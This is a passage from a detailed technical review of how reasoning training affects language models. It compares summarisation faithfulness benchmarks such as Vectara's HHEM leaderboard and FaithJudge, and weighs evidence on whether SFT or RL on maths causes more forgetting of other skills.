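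They then asked language models to rank the summaries of 100 SAMSum chats. The judges ranked V3 above R1 and Qwen2.5 above QwQ on all five criteria, including factual consistency, and rated GPT-4o and o1 about equal on most. But the judges were V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, which had also written the non-reasoning summaries, and language models may rank text in their own style higher. The reasoning models' summaries clearly match the human ones less closely, but the evidence that they are worse to read is much weaker.

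### Other kinds of document

*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested models on 100 documents from each of eight collections, including news, chats, scientific papers, book chapters and tables. GPT-4.1 summarised them with a plain prompt and with eight prompting methods that add reasoning, such as planning the summary first or revising a draft. Three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, also received the plain prompt.

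With two sample summaries in the prompt, GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt had the highest average ROUGE score, 21.63, just ahead of repeated revision at 21.58. Revision had the higher BERTScore, 86.3 to 85.0. (One table gives step-by-step prompting a ROUGE average of 21.95, but the method's scores on the eight collections average 21.40.) Without samples, three of the reasoning methods beat the plain prompt on both metrics. The three reasoning models had lower ROUGE averages than GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt, with or without samples.

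GPT-5 wrote the most faithful summaries according to AlignScore, a trained checker that estimates how well the source supports a summary. Without samples, it scored slightly higher than plain GPT-4.1, at 72.9 against 72.2. With two samples, GPT-5 scored 70.0 and plain GPT-4.1 scored 57.6.

Some of the AlignScore figures look wrong, though. The results for step-by-step prompting are identical with and without samples on all eight collections, so at least one set must be a copying error. Adding two samples also appears to cut plain GPT-4.1's score on news from 83.5 to 47.1 and raise its score on how-to articles from 40.7 to 89.1, changes so large that they are hard to believe.

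Across the 12 systems, Yuan and Zhang found a correlation of −0.685 between BERTScore and AlignScore, so systems whose summaries were closer to the human ones tended to be less faithful. Most of this correlation comes from the reasoning models. Among the nine GPT-4.1 set-ups alone, the correlation calculated from the published averages is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance with so few points. Plain GPT-4.1 also did fairly well on both measures, so the two don't have to conflict.

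Ratings by people are more informative here. Two doctoral students scored summaries of scientific papers, tables and how-to articles from 1 to 5.

| | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5 | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 | 4.02 |

The students rated the two models equal overall. GPT-5's summaries were more complete and somewhat more faithful, but also wordier, which helps explain its low ROUGE scores. Length doesn't explain o1's low scores in the same way, because without samples its summaries were about as long relative to the source as GPT-4.1's.

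Yuan and Zhang also varied how much the reasoning models thought. More thinking lowered GPT-5's AlignScore on the three collections they tested and barely changed its ROUGE scores. Results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. Its AlignScore on scientific papers was 0.88 without thinking, 0.98 with a thinking budget of 256 tokens and 0.75 with 1,024. These experiments measured the effect of thinking when a model is used, not the effect of training it to reason.

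### How a true statement can be unfaithful

A summary can be unfaithful to its source without being false. Vectara, whose tests are described below, used an article that states only that Weekly Idol is a show hosted by the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. R1 described the show as South Korean, which is true but not in the article.

To see how this addition affects the scores, suppose a model's plain summary is "Weekly Idol is a show hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn". A human reference might be "Weekly Idol is a show hosted by Jeong Hyeong-don and Defconn" or "Weekly Idol is a South Korean show hosted by Jeong Hyeong-don and Defconn". The table gives ROUGE-1 against each reference. For faithfulness, the separate claims are that Weekly Idol is a show, that Jeong hosts it, that Defconn hosts it and, where the summary includes it, that the show is South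 Korean.

| Summary | ROUGE-1, reference without nationality | ROUGE-1, reference with nationality | Claims supported by the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.92 | 0.85 | 3 of 3 |
| With "South Korean" added | 0.85 | 0.93 | 3 of 4 |
| With "North Korean" added | 0.85 | 0.86 | 3 of 4 |

When a summary adds a true fact that isn't in the article, ROUGE raises or lowers its score depending on whether the reference summary includes that fact. A faithfulness checker penalises true and false additions equally, because the article supports neither. If the checker rates whole summaries, as Vectara's does, one unsupported claim makes the entire summary count as unfaithful.

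### DeepSeek-R1's unsupported statements

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements, which it calls hallucinations. The company sells tools for detecting hallucinations, as well as retrieval software, which finds documents and has a language model answer from them. It therefore has a commercial interest in the problem and in its own detector.

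*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper written mostly by current and former Vectara staff, describes the method. In the original ranking, models summarised short articles (median length about 217 words) and were told to use only the text provided. A model's score was the percentage of its summaries flagged by a small classifier called HHEM.

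Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compares HHEM's results with those of large language models acting as judges. The table shows the percentage of summaries with unsupported statements.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
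| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89 | 2.69 | 1.39 | 1.89 |

R1 did worse than V3 with every set of judges, but the gap was large only with HHEM. The language-model judges reversed HHEM's ranking of the OpenAI models, putting o1 ahead of GPT-4o.

Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, suggests that harmless additions explain much of the difference between R1 and V3. Five people checked 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. They found unsupported statements in 46 of R1's summaries and judged them harmless in 33 of those (71.7%). Examples included adding "South Korean", writing "cannabis" where the article said "plants", and naming "COVID-19" where it gave only case numbers. V3 had 19 summaries with unsupported statements, 7 of them harmless. That leaves 13 summaries with more serious errors for R1 and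 12 for V3.

Vectara chose only pairs on which HHEM's verdicts differed, so the near-tie doesn't mean that the two models are equally reliable. Vectara acknowledges that this selection may have inflated the 71.7%. If the same proportions held for all the flagged summaries, the rate of more serious cases would be roughly 4.0% for R1 and 2.5% for V3. These rates are close to those from the language-model judges, and the same follow-up found that such judges miss most harmless additions when given a simple prompt. Much of R1's high score therefore seems to come from adding background knowledge, despite the prompt's instruction to leave it out.

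R1 supplied the missing fact from memory. The addition was harmless, but adding facts this way will produce errors when the model's memory is wrong or out of date. Someone summarising a contract or a medical record may also need to know that every statement comes from the document.

Vectara then tested whether R1's chain of thought was responsible. It gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written for each article and asked it to write the summary. HHEM flagged 3.3% of these summaries, slightly below V3's usual 3.9%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate was 1.5%. R1's reasoning therefore did not make V3 add more unsupported statements, and the cause more likely lies in how R1 turns its reasoning into a summary. R1's training may have caused this, but V3 also went through different later training, so comparing the two models can't show which stage of training was responsible.

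The size of the gap also varied between model families. HHEM flagged 16.1% of summaries from a preview version of QwQ-32B, compared with 3.0% from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It flagged 1.8% from the thinking version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.3% from the ordinary version.

### The choice of checker changes the ranking

HHEM makes many mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tested a public version on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 65.8%, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 52.6% on FaithBench, a set of deliberately difficult cases, partly because the set uses articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed.

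To improve on this, they developed FaithJudge, which shows a language model other summaries of the same article, with human notes on their errors, before it judges a new one. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. However, FaithJudge is more lenient on harmless additions. It passed 50 of the 84 summaries that people had labelled as containing only harmless unsupported statements.

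Reasoning models do much better under FaithJudge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports unsupported statements in 9.78% of outputs from an updated R1, compared with 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate of the models listed, at 6.26%. These tests also cover answering questions and describing data, so the rates aren't directly comparable with HHEM's. FaithJudge's leniency towards true additions may be one reason R1 looks so much better.

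In late 2025, Vectara replaced its original leaderboard with a harder one, which uses about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and a commercial version of HHEM. The prompt tells models not to infer anything or use their own knowledge. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Many strong reasoning models did badly, but the ranking doesn't show how the same models would have done without reasoning training, because it mixes developers, sizes and training methods.

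### A different test, with GPT-5 first

*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, reports a more favourable result for GPT-5. The researchers tested 37 models in Chinese and scored factual accuracy separately from "faithfulness", which covers following instructions and staying consistent with the text provided. GPT-5 in thinking mode ranked first overall, with 72 out of 100 for factual accuracy and 100 for faithfulness.

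This is consistent with GPT-5's poor result on Vectara's leaderboard. A model can follow instructions and avoid contradicting a short text, yet add an unsupported detail when it summarises a long one. The Hong Kong team did not test summarising itself, and its overall score partly measures how well models recall facts, whereas Vectara instructs models not to use recalled knowledge.

The ranking from HKU Business School, in *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, gives separate scores for several related models.

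| Models compared | Facts, reasoning version | Facts, other version | Faithfulness, reasoning version | Faithfulness, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking and ordinary | 73 | 64 | 92 | 96 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, thinking and ordinary | 60 | 57 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen3, thinking and ordinary | 55 | 51 | 76 | 76 |
| Grok 3, thinking and ordinary | 29 | 36 | 76 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 52 | 49 | 68 | 80 |
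| o3 and GPT-4o | 49 | 53 | 100 | 80 |

The school concludes that reasoning models such as Claude 4 Opus in thinking mode hallucinate less than general-purpose models. For Claude, Doubao, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, that advantage comes entirely from the factual questions. The reasoning version had a lower faithfulness score in four of the six pairs and a higher one only for o3. Small differences mean little, though, because a 4-point gap may come from a single answer. Every faithfulness score in the ranking is a multiple of 4, as it would be in a test of 25 items.

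### Reasoning models as judges of summaries

Recognising a good summary is a separate skill from writing one. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) asked models to score summaries of 100 news articles. They measured how well the scores agreed with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency, V3's scores matched the human ratings more closely than R1's (0.399 against 0.351), but R1's matched much more closely on consistency, the criterion closest to faithfulness (0.565 against 0.331).

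Not every reasoning model had that advantage. A version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on R1's answers also judged consistency better than the ordinary chat version, but a Llama model fine-tuned in the same way did worse than its counterpart, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o-mini. R1's own result makes it less likely that R1 adds unsupported material because it cannot recognise it.

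## Which training method causes the most loss?

SFT on solutions written by another model causes the largest measured losses, and RL usually causes the smallest. Continued pretraining can't be ranked with confidence, because no study has compared it with the other two methods using the same starting model and equal amounts of data. The true size of the SFT losses is also unclear, because several tests give almost no credit to answers in an unexpected form.

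### An audit of more than 20 models

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 published reasoning models and compared each with the model its developers had started from. The table lists 15 of them with their Transferability Index for non-reasoning tasks. This index divides the change on those tasks by the gain in maths, so a negative figure means a loss.

| Reasoning model | Starting model | Method | Index |
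|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | chat | SFT | −166.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Reasoning | chat | SFT | −128.0 |
| General-Reasoner-14B, SFT version | base | SFT | −56.6 |
| s1.1-32B | chat | SFT | −36.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | chat | SFT | −34.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | chat | SFT | −28.0 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | chat | SFT | −24.5 |
| LIMO-32B | chat | SFT | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | maths base | SFT | −3.1 |
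| DAPO-Qwen-32B | base | RL | −6.8 |
| SimpleRL-7B | base | RL | +11.4 |
| General-Reasoner-14B, RL version | base | RL | +38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SimpleRL | base | RL | +76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-SimpleRL | base | RL | +76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL | base | RL | +104.5 |

All nine SFT models have a negative index, and five of the six RL models have a positive one. Huan and colleagues concluded that the training method predicts transfer better than model size or family does.

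However, seven of the nine SFT models began as chat models, while all six RL models began as base models. A base model often answers in the wrong form, so almost any training on questions and answers can raise its scores. A chat model has already learned to answer properly, so its scores have further to fall.

The two General-Reasoner models don't have this problem because both started from Qwen3-14B-Base. Huan and colleagues trained the SFT version themselves on 232,000 examples covering maths and other subjects such as chemistry and business. It still got worse at non-reasoning tasks, while the RL version improved.

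### The same maths problems, two methods

The controlled experiment also used Qwen3-14B-Base, this time with 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, the larger model Qwen3-32B solved the problems, and the team kept only solutions with a correct final answer. For RL, the 14B model wrote 16 answers to each problem and earned a reward for each correct one. The team switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty can't explain any stability under RL.

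The table gives the scores on the four non-reasoning tests. CoQA measures how well a model answers questions about a passage, MC-TACO measures its common sense about time, IFEval measures how well it follows instructions, and HaluEval measures how well it recognises invented content in an answer.

| | CoQA | MC-TACO | IFEval | HaluEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 35.7 | 45.7 |
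| SFT, thinking on | 1.7 | 38.2 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, thinking off | 5.3 | 66.1 | 41.4 | 3.3 | 29.0 |
| RL | 28.2 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 40.7 | 53.2 |

RL beat both SFT versions on every test. It also did best in maths, averaging 53.8% against 49.8% for SFT with thinking on. SFT did help with other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions and planning. There the average rose from 30.2% to 45.3% with thinking on, and to 51.0% with RL. (The published table prints 60.0% for RL, but the four scores in it average 51.0%.)

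The HaluEval scores are misleading. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would earn about 50%, yet the SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. They must have failed to give a readable yes or no in nearly every case. The fall on IFEval, from 69.2% to about 42%, is better evidence of real damage, because IFEval measures how well models follow instructions.

The two methods also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The rate was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting under SFT. But their models then learned the new task less well, even with five times as many passes through the data. The high rate is therefore partly necessary for SFT to work.

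After further experiments, Huan and colleagues now attribute the better transfer to on-policy training rather than to RL itself, in the version of their paper accepted for ICML 2026. On-policy training means training a model on answers it has just produced. They report that it helps with both RL and supervised learning.

### How far the models drifted

Huan and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. As a model processes a question, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. The team used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists vary most, and kept the top two. They averaged over questions to get one point per layer, then over layers to get a single centre for each model. The drift is the distance between the centres before and after training.

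| | Drift, maths | Drift, other reasoning | Drift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking on | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, thinking off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

RL caused the least drift in every column, but drift is not closely related to the loss. On non-reasoning tasks, RL and SFT with thinking on drifted almost equally far, yet their scores differ by 32 points. SFT with thinking off drifted three times as far as SFT with thinking on and scored higher. The drift measure keeps only two directions, so it may miss changes that affect the scores.

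The second analysis compared the probabilities that the models gave to each possible next token $v$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities $q$ is from another set $p$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the model's token probabilities are the same before and after training. Suppose a model gave one token a 90% chance and another 10%, and training changed both to 50%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If training lowered the 90% only to 83%, the divergence would be about 0.02.

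After SFT with thinking off, the model's average divergence from the starting model was 0.372 on maths problems and 0.283 on IFEval's instructions. After RL, it was 0.084 and 0.019. By this measure, RL hardly changed the model's choice of words on ordinary requests.

The team then had each trained model write a text and checked how highly the starting model would have ranked each token. The average shift in rank was 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for SFT with thinking off. In one example, the models had to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The RL model shifted 14 tokens, including the brackets and "formally". The SFT model shifted 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several repeats of "Wait". Longer answers contain more tokens that can shift, so these counts exaggerate the difference. The SFT model had used habits from maths solutions in an email, and it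 could plausibly do the same in a translation.

### The same experiment with a second model

RL looked less harmless when Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used the maths problems and teacher solutions from Huan and colleagues to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table adds three knowledge tests: HEAD-QA (healthcare exams), GPQA (graduate-level science) and another set of science questions.

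| Test | Qwen, start | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma, start | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| HEAD-QA | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 38.7 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
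| Science | 42.2 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 |

The team ran 14 tests outside maths. SFT lowered Gemma's score on all 14 and Qwen's on ten. RL lowered Gemma's score on ten and Qwen's on six, mostly by much less than SFT did. Qwen lost 6.6 points on IFEval after RL, although Huan and colleagues had found a slight gain on that test with nearly the same recipe.

In one of the RL failures, a prompt asked for facts about axolotls, which the model was supposed to request from an outside tool with a single command. The starting model wrote the command and stopped. After RL, the model wrote the same correct command, but the test marked it wrong because the model then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the command several times. A model that adds text after a correct translation would lose points in the same way.

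The zero scores under SFT almost certainly come from answers that were badly formatted or too long. Qwen's score on the science questions fell from 42.2% to 0%, but its score on GPQA, which also covers science, rose by nearly 14 points. The science test allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with 32,768 for GPQA, so Qwen, which reasons at length after SFT, may have reached the limit before finishing its answers.

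HEAD-QA and MC-TACO avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything. The scoring program takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. After SFT, Qwen's scores on these two tests did not fall, and Gemma's fell by 5 and 9 points. Gemma's losses are real but far smaller than the collapses elsewhere in the table. These results suggest that SFT damaged how the models answer more than what they know.

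Gemma's score on the MATH problems slipped from 80.9% to 80.3% under SFT, so learning more maths does not explain its larger losses. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the teacher and student were poorly matched. The training solutions came from a Qwen model, so they were probably closer to what the Qwen student would have written itself.

### Five ways of teaching maths

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five training strategies: continued pretraining, SFT on science and engineering questions, SFT on short maths solutions, SFT on long ones, and RL. It tested reasoning in areas such as logic, science and code, but not translation or summarisation. The table counts the tests outside maths on which each model scored higher or lower than its baseline.

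| Training | Baseline built on | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining (DeepSeekMath) | DeepSeek-Coder | 6 | 2 |
| Continued pretraining (Rho-Math) | Mistral-7B | 4 | 4 |
| SFT, 10 million science and engineering questions | Mistral-7B | 4 | 3 |
| SFT, short solutions in words | Mistral-7B | 2 | 6 |
| SFT, short solutions with code | Mistral-7B | 2 | 6 |
| SFT, long solutions (LIMO) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 6 | 0 |
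| SFT, long solutions (s1.1) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5 | 1 |
| RL from the general base model | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 1 |
| RL from the maths base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 0 |

(The team's text reports seven and eight declines for the two sets of short solutions, but its table of scores shows six for each.)

DeepSeekMath improved on six of eight tests, which Zhou and colleagues highlight as a success for training on raw maths text. But it started from a code model with weak general scores. Rho-Math started from a general model and improved on only four of the eight. It isn't a standard case either, because a second model chose which tokens it learned from.

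WinoGrande is the closest of the eight tests to ordinary language. It measures whether a model can tell what a word in an everyday sentence refers to. Scores fell for all five models in the first five rows, by 1.0 point for DeepSeekMath and by 2.9 to 5.5 points for the four built on Mistral. One test is weak evidence, but the drops are a reason not to treat gains in reasoning as gains in language.

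The short solutions did harm even though the team had mixed them with an equal amount of general conversation. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had found a similar trade-off in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. They fine-tuned small models on maths solutions from a much larger model, and the small models gained maths ability but lost general ability.

Long solutions had the opposite effect. To test whether length was the reason, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the answers in s1.1's training set of roughly 1,000 questions to an average of about 419 tokens. A model trained on the short answers did worse than the starting model on five of six tests. On LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles in prose, the starting model scored 65.4%, the model trained on long answers 73.9% and the model trained on short answers 59.6%.

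Much of the benefit probably comes from thinking longer during the test. On LogiQA, s1.1 wrote about 3,850 tokens per answer, compared with 414 for the starting model. Extra thinking helps with logic puzzles, but it did little for most of the translation models described earlier, so these gains may not carry over to translation.

The RL results also give some evidence about RL after continued pretraining. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.5%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had continued pretraining on maths, scored 59.5%. RL on maths problems raised the maths model's score to 70.7% but hardly changed the general model's, which fell to 79.5%. RL seems to raise general scores most when they start low.

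### Why Harmon and colleagues saw no difference

Harmon and colleagues reported SFT and RL models together because the two methods produced similar amounts of forgetting and backward transfer. In models trained from a base model, they generally found big gains in maths and logic and little forgetting, apart from moderate losses in knowledge and large ones in culture. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was the exception, with severe losses.

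For models that started from a chat model, the amount of data mattered. After SFT on about a thousand examples, the models forgot little and gained little. After training on large data sets, the results varied so much that the team found no single explanation. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, showed low to moderate forgetting and moderate gains. Models trained on a narrower set of code problems forgot a lot and gained little.

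This is weak evidence that SFT and RL do equal harm. Harmon and colleagues tested few RL models, and had no pair of SFT and RL models that shared a starting model and a set of problems. One of the RL models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had gone through SFT first. Another, Intellect-2, forgot almost nothing, but it had barely improved at the maths it was trained on.

The results for small data sets conflict more directly with the audit. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in s1.1 and LIMO. Huan and colleagues gave the same models negative scores, down to −166.3 for the smallest s1.1. Zhou and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter versions improved on nearly everything. Differences in the starting model or the breadth of the data can't explain this disagreement, because all three teams tested the same models.

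The remaining differences are in the tests and the scoring. Huan and colleagues used tasks that require a short answer in a set format, which a model that usually writes out its reasoning can easily break. Harmon and colleagues let the models reason before choosing an option, and Zhou and colleagues picked hard problems where long reasoning helps. The index also makes losses look larger when a model has gained little in maths. Translation and summarisation are more like Huan and colleagues' tasks than the others, since the user wants only the translation or summary.

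The starting model and the breadth of the training data matter in other comparisons. Gemma lost more than Qwen when both were trained on the same solutions, and models trained narrowly on code lost more than OpenThinker. But some of the code models put their answers inside Python programs, so their gap with OpenThinker partly reflects answer format.

### Why RL may disturb a model less

The best-known explanation comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). A new task usually has many good solutions, and the paper argues that RL settles on one close to what the model already does. SFT trains the model to imitate whatever solutions the teacher wrote, which may be very different.

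Suppose a model answers a maths problem wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by algebra 30% of the time, and correctly with a diagram 10% of the time. RL rewards both correct methods. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the correct methods the same, the model ends up using algebra 75% of the time and diagrams 25% of the time. SFT on a teacher that always draws diagrams would push the model towards 100% diagrams. If it got there, both models would solve the problem every time, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old one would be $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$ for RL and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for SFT.

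Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general form of this. If the reward is either right or wrong, RL converges on the perfect-scoring model that diverges least from the starting model. The proof assumes that if a network can represent two models, it can also represent any blend of them, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

To predict forgetting, the team measured the divergence on prompts from the new task:

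$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $x$ is a prompt. The measure needs no data from old tasks, so a developer could watch it during training. (The proof concerns the divergence taken in the opposite direction, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which predicted forgetting almost as well in a toy experiment.)

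The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or RL without a KL penalty. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills, which largely addresses the concern about learning rates. As RL models improved at the new task, their average score on six older tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, stayed nearly flat. SFT models' scores on those tests fell as they improved at the new task, most sharply when they learned maths.

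The toy experiment used a small network that had learned to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. The team then trained it further on digits alone. A curve based on $D$ explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% in the toy network, depending on how the team measured it. This fits the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, which kept most of its knowledge even though its weights changed a great deal.

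Two further tests suggest that the answers a model is trained on matter more than the training method. When the team chose digit labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, the model forgot even less after SFT than after RL. A model trained with SFT on an RL model's outputs retained as much as the RL model did.

Chen and colleagues also trace RL's advantage to on-policy data. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on three tasks and measured how far the average score on other tasks fell. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned an arithmetic game, SFT raised its game score by 10.4 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 29.2. RL raised the game score by 29.2 points without lowering that average. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler RL algorithm caused just as little forgetting.

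The answers must also be recent, because a model changes as it trains and its old answers gradually become less like what it would write now. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, and it still forgot a lot. Collecting new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting.

### Does KL divergence really predict forgetting?

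Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) supports the link between how far training moves a model from its starting point and how much the model forgets. It reports that, in tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT moved the model furthest and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it close to its starting point. However, the tests were mainly maths word problems.

Chen and colleagues found that the link between divergence and forgetting does not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one data set, but often with less on another. Each correlation was based on only six data points. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model's output diverged further than the SFT model's, but the RL model kept more of its old ability. So RL may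 well protect old skills for reasons that $D$ doesn't capture.

The argument also has a gap, because $D$ describes how the model behaves on maths prompts, and translation prompts are different. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the KL penalty in GRPO, which keeps the model close to the old one on the current task, protects an earlier task only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

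Cheng and colleagues show how RL could do harm without teaching a model anything new. In their simplified theory, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and RL on maths keeps only the strategies that maths rewards. Let $S$ be the strategies that survive and $M$ the ones that work for another task. The chance of picking a working strategy for that task becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}(M) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(S \cap M)}{P_{\text{before}}(S)}.$$

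For example, a model might respond to a translation request by translating directly (80%), by reasoning first and then translating (15%), or by analysing the sentence without translating it (5%). If maths training keeps only the two strategies that involve reasoning, in the same proportion, the chance of getting a translation falls from 95% to 75% ($15/20$).

The direct evidence on translation favours RL less than the general tests do. InstructGPT's largest version lost far more translation quality in RL than in SFT, though its reward came from human preferences and its SFT data were not maths solutions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also translated worse after RL that taught it to solve maths problems directly. Nobody has yet compared the same model's translations after RL and after SFT on the same maths problems, so RL's advantage over SFT remains unproven for translation.

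## Is the lost ability erased, or only harder to bring out?

Much of the measured loss is ability that a model still has but doesn't show when prompted in the usual way. Solved examples in the prompt, a little extra training or a shorter chain of thought often recover part of the score, and occasionally all of it. The losses that remain are mainly in factual knowledge and following exact instructions. Nobody appears to have tried these remedies on a model that translates or summarises worse after maths training, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

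### Three explanations

Suppose a model translated French well before its maths training and badly afterwards. One explanation is that the training overwrote the weights the skill depended on, erasing the skill. In that case, better prompts should make no difference, and retraining would have to teach the model French again.

Another explanation is that the model can still translate but misreads the request, for example as a problem to solve, or answers in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. If so, a few sample translations in the prompt should restore the score, as should a small amount of retraining, even on data that doesn't include the language being tested.

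The remaining explanation is that needless thinking makes the translation worse. The model can follow the request and translate the sentence straight away, but it writes a long chain of thought first. If so, switching thinking off should help.

These predictions are less clear-cut than they look. A failed prompt doesn't prove that a skill is gone, because another prompt might still work. Switching thinking off can itself make the output worse if the model has come to depend on its chain of thought, as the models trained on Swiss legal texts did. A single model may also have all three problems at once.

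### What solved examples bring back

Harmon and colleagues found that specialised base models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, seemed to have lost a great deal of ability when given only instructions and a question. The apparent loss was much smaller when the prompt included a few solved examples.

When asked who was president of the United States, a coding model might answer and then continue into code, often with further answers inside it. The scoring program then had trouble identifying which answer to count. Another model, which Nvidia had fine-tuned on code problems, gave a number when the options were numbers, although the prompt asked for the option's letter. A human marker would probably have accepted that answer.

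Adding examples to the prompt did not remove the whole loss, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still showed 12.9 points of forgetting. Overwriting could explain at most those 12.9 points, and may explain less, because a better prompt might recover more.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is a more extreme case. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. A more lenient scoring program could not have marked such answers correct. But they don't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model trained on maths problems may have responded badly to a history question in an unfamiliar format. Its developers got a much higher score on science questions with five examples in the prompt, which also suggests that the knowledge may remain.

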